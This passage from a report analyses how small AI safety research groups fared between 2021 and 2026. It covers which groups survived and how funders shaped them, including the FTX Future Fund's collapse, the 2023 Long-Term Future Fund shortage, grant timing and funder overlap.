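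The PIBBSS organizers applied for money to run the program again. In March 2026, the online map of the field announced in *Map of AI Safety v2* still listed a three-month PIBBSS fellowship. People use the map to find programs to apply to, so its makers would probably hear if the fellowship had stopped. PIBBSS therefore counts as active as of March 2026, though the evidence is modest.

### ALTER's move toward standards

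ALTER, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, is an Israeli nonprofit that works on AI, biosecurity and public health. It has spent years trying to get iodine added to salt in Israel. It also employs Vanessa Kosoy, who leads CoRAL, a research team developing mathematical tools for aligning an AI's objectives with human values.

That team is now largely separate from ALTER. By mid-2026, according to ALTER, the team had its own funding until about the end of 2027, and ALTER mainly gave it administrative support. ALTER's own priority was AI policy, especially technical standards. David Manheim, who runs ALTER, takes part in the international committee that writes these standards.

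One of these standards, on human oversight of AI systems, was nearly final. A bank might use an AI system to refuse loans and have one employee approve each refusal. If she handles 500 in an eight-hour day, she has under a minute for each and will probably approve nearly all of them, yet the bank can still tell a court that a person oversees every decision. Under the draft standard, having someone "in the loop" in name only is not enough. The standard isn't binding, but courts and regulators may consult it when they decide whether a company followed good practice.

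This kind of influence is slow and hard to measure. ALTER reports that language models estimated a 40% probability that a recent proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had drawn on ALTER's 2025 paper about audit standards boards. A language model can't determine what Hassabis or his staff had read, so its estimate shows at most that the two proposals are similar.

ALTER's first grant is not known. By mid-2026 it expected to have money until the end of 2028 if it could finalize new grants, mostly from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It counts as active at that point, though its aims are so broad that it could change nearly all its projects without abandoning those aims.

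### Seven outcomes

Less is known about the last two groups. Team Shard is a small group of independent researchers looking for ways to use rewards to reliably give an AI system particular values. Cavendish Labs planned a live-in institute in Vermont for AI safety and pandemic prevention. One member called it a "relatively low-budget alternative" to working in the San Francisco Bay Area, and said the group had found a place for the summer at under $1 per square foot a month. The map still listed both groups in March 2026, but nobody uses it to apply to either one, as they would to a fellowship, so its makers might not notice if either had stopped operating.

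| Group | First known money | Outcome and latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $425,800, Open Philanthropy, October 2021 | Active, January 2026 |
| PIBBSS | Not known | Active, March 2026 |
| ALTER | Not known | Active, mid-2026 |
| AI Safety Support | $200,000, Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2021 | Dissolved, July 2023 |
| Refine | Conjecture's own money, 2022 | Dissolved, November 2022 |
| Team Shard | Not known | Unclear, listed in March 2026 |
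| Cavendish Labs | Not known | Unclear, listed in March 2026 |

The count depends heavily on the two borderline groups.

| Outcome | All seven | Without AI Safety Support and Cavendish Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 3 | 3 |
| Pivoted | 0 | 0 |
| Dissolved | 2 | 1 |
| Unclear | 2 | 1 |

Three survivors out of seven groups is a rate of 43%, and three out of five is 60%, so a few months' difference in a founding date can change whether most of the groups seem to have survived.

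Larsen and Lifland could include only groups they had heard of, and a group that began and failed before August 2022 had little chance of appearing on their list. The additions to that list are probably more biased toward groups that lasted or left a record. PIBBSS and ALTER are easy to find partly because they lasted long enough to publish reviews and updates, and AI Safety Support because Hepburn wrote a farewell post. Groups that stopped without an announcement are much harder to find. If there were five of them, three of the twelve groups would still be active.

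A count based on a current directory would look even better. The online map has a "graveyard" for discontinued projects, which helps, but in March 2026 it still described Aligned AI by its original research.

But the count leaves out the larger organizations. Anthropic, ARC and Redwood Research were all still operating in 2026, and including them would raise the share of active groups to six in ten.

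The count also leaves out institutions founded earlier, so it can't show whether new groups fail more often. The overview has an entry for the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong and Kulveit had worked, because a group there studied the incentives of AI systems. The institute was almost two decades old when it closed in April 2024. It blamed growing "administrative headwinds" within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*.

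## How did dependence on a few grantmakers shape which groups lasted?

AI Safety Support and the Center for AI Safety both received money from the FTX Future Fund. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Open Philanthropy gave the Center more than $5 million within the month. AI Safety Support closed the following summer. The Center was larger and may have had the better case for funding, but it also had another funder rich enough to replace the Future Fund.

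### From an application to a payment

Few funders were open to applicants they didn't already know. The Long-Term Future Fund took applications from anyone at any time. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, finds most of its grants through its own research, and Macroscopic Ventures leaves most proposals unanswered, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide that the donation site Manifund updates. The FTX Future Fund held a three-week open call in spring 2022 and funded 69 of the more than 1,700 applications it received, about 4%.

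*An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a LessWrong post last updated in January 2025, puts the median AI safety grant at about $257,000 for Open Philanthropy, $100,000 for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and $25,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund. A few very large grants pulled Open Philanthropy's average up to $1.67 million.

Small grants often covered a year or less. The Long-Term Future Fund gave the forecasting site Manifold Markets $200,000 to support three people for four months. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now also makes grants, offers seed money for six to twelve months. Longer commitments tend to go to groups with a track record, such as BlueDot, which received $25.6 million over three years from Coefficient Giving.

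When a grant ended, a group usually had to apply again. SFF now offers quick awards called Speculation Grants, which can help cover the gap between grants. About 40 people each control a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 for these awards, and an applicant who receives one is guaranteed a place in SFF's next full round.

Many groups also needed a fiscal sponsor, and so did some of the funders. The Long-Term Future Fund belonged to EA Funds, a sponsored project of two charities called Effective Ventures, so a donation to the fund was legally a donation to one of those charities. Trouble at the charities could therefore slow grants to people who had never dealt with them. After FTX collapsed, one of the fund's managers left because serving on the Effective Ventures board took too much time.

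### Recommenders and regrantors

Recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) estimate how useful more money would be to each applicant instead of voting on applications. Software then uses those estimates to simulate many ways of delegating the budget among the recommenders, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

In a simplified case, a donor has $400,000 and consults two recommenders about a theory group that wants $200,000 and a benchmark group that could use $400,000. The first recommender thinks a dollar does 10 units of good at the theory group and 6 at the benchmark group. The second thinks it does 0 and 7. If the donor lets each recommender direct half the money, the theory group gets its full $200,000. If the donor averages their estimates instead, the theory group has 5 and the benchmark group 6.5, so the benchmark group gets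 everything.

This is good for unusual ideas, but it leaves the theory group dependent on one recommender. If that person doesn't serve in the next round, the group may get nothing even if its work is just as good. The totals are also hard to predict. In its main round of 2026, SFF expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million but recommended $63.13 million. One of the round's three tracks accounted for $31.22 million of that, against an estimate of $2 million to $4 million.

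Regranting relies even more on one person's judgment. At the FTX Future Fund, a regrantor proposed a grant from an individual budget, and the fund's staff checked it for possible harm and conflicts of interest, typically approving it within 72 hours. Part of a regrantor's pay depended on whether the fund itself later supported projects the regrantor had first funded.

By mid-June 2022, more than 100 regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. Of these, 60 were for AI, and 110 were below $50,000. The fund kept the list of regrantors private, which protected them from lobbying but left applicants who didn't know a regrantor with no obvious way to find one.

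### The year of the Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund announced its launch on 28 February 2022 and said it could in principle distribute up to $1 billion that year. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which about $20 million was for AI. Its commitments had reached $210 million by 1 September, according to *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), a short report on the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that AI safety projects received about $32 million between February and August.

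The Future Fund gave some of its money to organizations close to its leaders. Fortune (2022) reported grants of $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. Nick Beckstead, the fund's chief executive, and William MacAskill, a fund adviser and co-founder of effective altruism, also advised Longview.

The fund's team resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Fortune quoted their open letter, which said there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Groups that had hired people expecting this money now had salaries to pay and no income to cover them.

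Groups that had already received FTX money risked having to give it back. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* says that recipients had to return many of the donations made after 11 August 2022. Suppose a group received $200,000 that September and had spent $80,000 by November. If it set aside the remaining $120,000 in case of a clawback, it had to stop work at once. If it kept going, it might later owe $200,000 that it no longer had. Larger recipients faced a similar risk, and in 2023 the FTX estate sought details of FTX's payments to the Center for AI Safety.

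Open Philanthropy was the main source of emergency money. It paused most new grants aimed at the long-term future but said it would honor existing commitments and pay what was needed to avoid costly disruption to its core grantees. It also invited applications from Future Fund grantees working in its own areas, including those who wanted to return their Future Fund money. Its employee Bastian Stern told donors with at least $100,000 to give that they could contribute to this effort or ask to see the applications.

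Open Philanthropy eventually spent $753,162 on career transitions for people stranded by the Future Fund's collapse, and it recorded its rescue grants to organizations separately. This support was generous, but it made the field more dependent on one funder. A project that Open Philanthropy didn't want to fund could no longer turn to the Future Fund, which had been the main alternative.

### The shortage of 2023

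Many of the smaller projects turned to the Long-Term Future Fund, which was badly prepared for them. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), the resignation post of its chair, Asya Bergal, the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants in 2020. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. Its managers had other jobs and typically gave it three to ten hours a week, and EA Funds had only one full-time employee.

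The median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few applicants waited a very long time. Bergal apologized and took much of the blame. She had replaced three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications, which brought in better projects but gave part-time managers a separate deadline for every applicant. FTX's collapse then brought more applications and made each decision harder, since a refusal was more likely to end a project.

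In August 2023, Linch and calebp (2023) wrote in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* that the fund was also short of money. It wanted $6.2 million for the next six months and expected about $700,000 from individual donors. Open Philanthropy had provided 40% of the fund's money in 2022, but it was replacing its fixed grants with a temporary offer of $2 for every $1 that others gave. That would turn the $700,000 into $2.1 million and leave a gap of $4.1 million.

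The match was meant to make the fund more independent, but in the short run it also made the fund's income more sensitive to small donors. If they gave $100,000 less, the fund received $300,000 less. By mid-September the appeal had raised about $3.3 million including the match, and by 21 December donors had given enough for EA Funds to claim the full $3.5 million available from Open Philanthropy for the fund.

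Some AI safety funding grew during the shortage. SFF's giving roughly doubled, from $16 million in 2022 to $33 million in 2023. The shortage hurt new and small projects most because the Future Fund had supported many of them and the Long-Term Future Fund was struggling to replace it.

### A twelve-month grant

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives a rule of thumb that an employee costs an organization about twice their gross salary. A research group of five people on modest salaries of $60,000 would therefore cost $600,000 a year, or $50,000 a month. The median SFF grant would pay for two months and the median Open Philanthropy grant for about five, so the group would need either one unusually large grant or several ordinary ones to last a year.

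If the staff are entitled to two months' notice, the group must give it by 31 October to close without debts, so it needs a funder's answer by then.

| Funder and pace | Time to an answer | Latest date to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, median in 2022–23 | 29 days | 2 October |
| Long-Term Future Fund, mean | 54 days | 7 September |
| Coefficient Giving, stated limit for field-building projects | 3 months | 31 July |
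| SFF, main round of 2026 | 161 days | 22 April, when the round closed |

The first date is risky because half of all applicants wait longer than the median. Allowing three months is more realistic, which means applying by the end of July. But if the funder says no on 31 October, the group has no time to ask anyone else. To leave time for a second three-month wait, it has to apply by the end of April.

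By then the group has worked for four months. If it spent two of those recruiting, a grantmaker sees about two months of results and has to judge the group mostly on its founders and their original idea. Research that takes a year to produce results can't influence the decision whether to fund a second year.

The group could also shrink early. If it gives three people notice at the end of August, when it has $200,000 left, it can pay everyone through October and the remaining two until the end of March. If it waits for the answer, it keeps the team together but has no money after December. Apart Research had less time than this when it appealed for money in spring 2025, as its funds were due to run out in June. The Cooperative AI Foundation had $15 million pledged before it legally existed, so it could plan over several years.

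### Why people left

The evidence on why people left small groups is mostly anecdotal, and more of it comes from grantmakers than from those who left. EA Funds says that applicants who can't get money in time may choose a doctorate or a secure job instead. In 2023, Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, said that many people finishing the MATS training program were asking for money to continue their research. He considered their applications urgent and better than usual, but the fund couldn't afford to support them all.

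Large laboratories offered those people a salary that didn't depend on the next application. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Conjecture were together spending about $32 million a year on safety teams, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It excludes most of their spending on computing, so the true figure was probably higher. That is about what SFF gave to all causes in 2023. (The same post puts Conjecture's venture funding at $25 million, well above outside estimates of about $10 million for 2022 alone.)

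Small groups needed bigger budgets to compete on pay. The Fund for Alignment Research advertised for engineers at up to $200,000 a year. At that salary, the five-person group would need about $2 million a year under the rule of thumb, and hardly any funders made grants that large to new groups.

Some researchers left for reasons other than money. Several left Conjecture after it changed its agenda, and Luke Marks went from an Apart fellowship to one at Anthropic, the kind of move Apart's program was meant to enable. Researchers who join a laboratory's safety team still work on alignment, but work on their former group's idea may end when they leave.

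Grantmakers left too. Bergal wrote that most departing managers of the Long-Term Future Fund wanted to prioritize their other work. She also thought the fund had changed from a lively place for discussion into a "solitary grantmaking machine". New managers needed more of her help with each application, so turnover made applicants wait longer. In 2026, Michael Belinsky, who led the AI safety program at the foundation Schmidt Sciences, moved to the OpenAI Foundation.

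### How much money there was

No single count covers 2021 to 2026, and the available counts define AI safety differently. SFF's figures for 2021 and 2022 come from a copy of its homepage at Longterm Wiki. The AI safety figures come from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* for 2022 to 2024 and from Manifund for 2025 and 2026.

| Year | Total | Largest known funder | Other main funders |
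|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not known | Not known | SFF $20M (all causes) |
| 2022 | Not known | Not known | FTX Future Fund about $32M by August, SFF $16M and Long-Term Future Fund $12M (both all causes) |
| 2023 | $80M from three funders | Open Philanthropy $46M (57%) | SFF $30M (37%), Long-Term Future Fund $4.3M (5%) |
| 2024 | $111M | Open Philanthropy $63.6M (57%) | SFF $13.2M (12%), US National Science Foundation $10M (9%), OpenAI $9.9M (9%) |
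| 2025 | $566M | Coefficient Giving $409M (72%) | Longview $60M (11%), SFF $35M (6%), Macroscopic $30M (5%) |
| 2026, expected | $1.85B | Coefficient Giving $1B (54%) | OpenAI Foundation $250M (13%), Longview $200M (11%), Macroscopic and Astralis $100M each (5% each), SFF $64M (3%) |

Much of the jump between 2024 and 2025 comes from a change in how funding was counted. Manifund includes all of two Coefficient Giving funds, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. Funding still grew, since Coefficient Giving puts its own 2025 commitments to technical safety, security and field-building at $351 million, more than five times the 2024 estimate for the same funder.

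The number of funders has grown faster than the number of donors behind them. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants, also supplied $29 million of SFF's main round in 2026, and Jaan Tallinn supplied the other $34 million. Both are backing Lightcone Commons, the new grant platform. In July 2026, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had long been in the field.

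One new source of funding is the UK government. Its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from several governments, companies and foundations. The total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, by the time the institute announced the first 60 projects (UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and expert reviewers assessed 101 full proposals. The funded projects include work by economists at Yale and MIT on rules and incentives for AI systems.

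UK AISI's Alignment Project reached many people outside the usual networks, but it is less useful to a small group that has to pay its staff every year, because its grants of £50,000 to £1 million were for particular research projects. The institute had said that a second round would open in the summer of 2026, but according to *The Alignment Project*, a similar program is now unlikely this year.

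Much of the expected new money comes from AI companies. The Long-Term Future Fund says funders are discussing how to spend billions of dollars from those companies' employees. Groups that study or criticize AI companies would then rely on people whose wealth depends on those companies. Some funders have taken precautions. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their staff, and Coefficient Giving says it will by default donate its stakes in AI safety companies to the Against Malaria Foundation.

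### Good work or familiar ideas?

Funders have some reason to trust their own judgment. Linch and calebp argue that the Long-Term Future Fund's managers choose grants well because they spend most of their time doing the kind of work they fund. The fund gave early support to MATS, which grew into an established program, and to Vanessa Kosoy, whose mathematical research now has its own funding.

People in this field also tend to know one another, and some have both led alignment organizations and helped award grants. Adam Gleave, who co-founded the Fund for Alignment Research, was for a time a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund. Deger Turan led the AI Objectives Institute when it appeared on SFF's grant list in 2023, and he was one of SFF's recommenders a year later. In 2026 SFF set up a panel of outside organizations to comment on disputed proposals. Its members include the Center for AI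 Safety and FAR.AI, which won funding in 2022. SFF says the panel has no power to decide.

The fund manager who left after the FTX collapse said they had also stayed away because they had doubts about a system that "moved money primarily within existing social circles" with little supervision. In a related appeal for independent donors, Linch and calebp said they wanted small projects to be able to disagree with Open Philanthropy without hurting their chances of a grant.

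The overlap matters more when funders tend to make the same decisions. Suppose a group applies to five funders, each with a 30% chance of saying yes. If they decide independently, the group has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one grant. If all five follow the same opinion, the chance is 30%. Many groups would then close while others with equally good work survived because the funders happened to share their ideas.

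Having several independent funders also makes a harmful project more likely to get funded. If each of five such funders has a 10% chance of missing the harm, the chance that at least one funds the project is about 41%, compared with 10% if they rely on one shared judgment. Grantmakers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it is a reasonable argument for letting funders compare notes. The argument is strongest for projects that could do serious damage, such as research that makes AI more capable. It does little to justify a shared veto over an interpretability team or a summer school, where the worst likely outcome is some wasted money.

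Later success doesn't settle the question, because the grants that let a group succeed often came from the same few donors. Tracking the applicants that funders rejected would be a better test. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was working with outside investigators to compare its past grants with Open Philanthropy's, but such a comparison leaves out the groups that neither funder supported.
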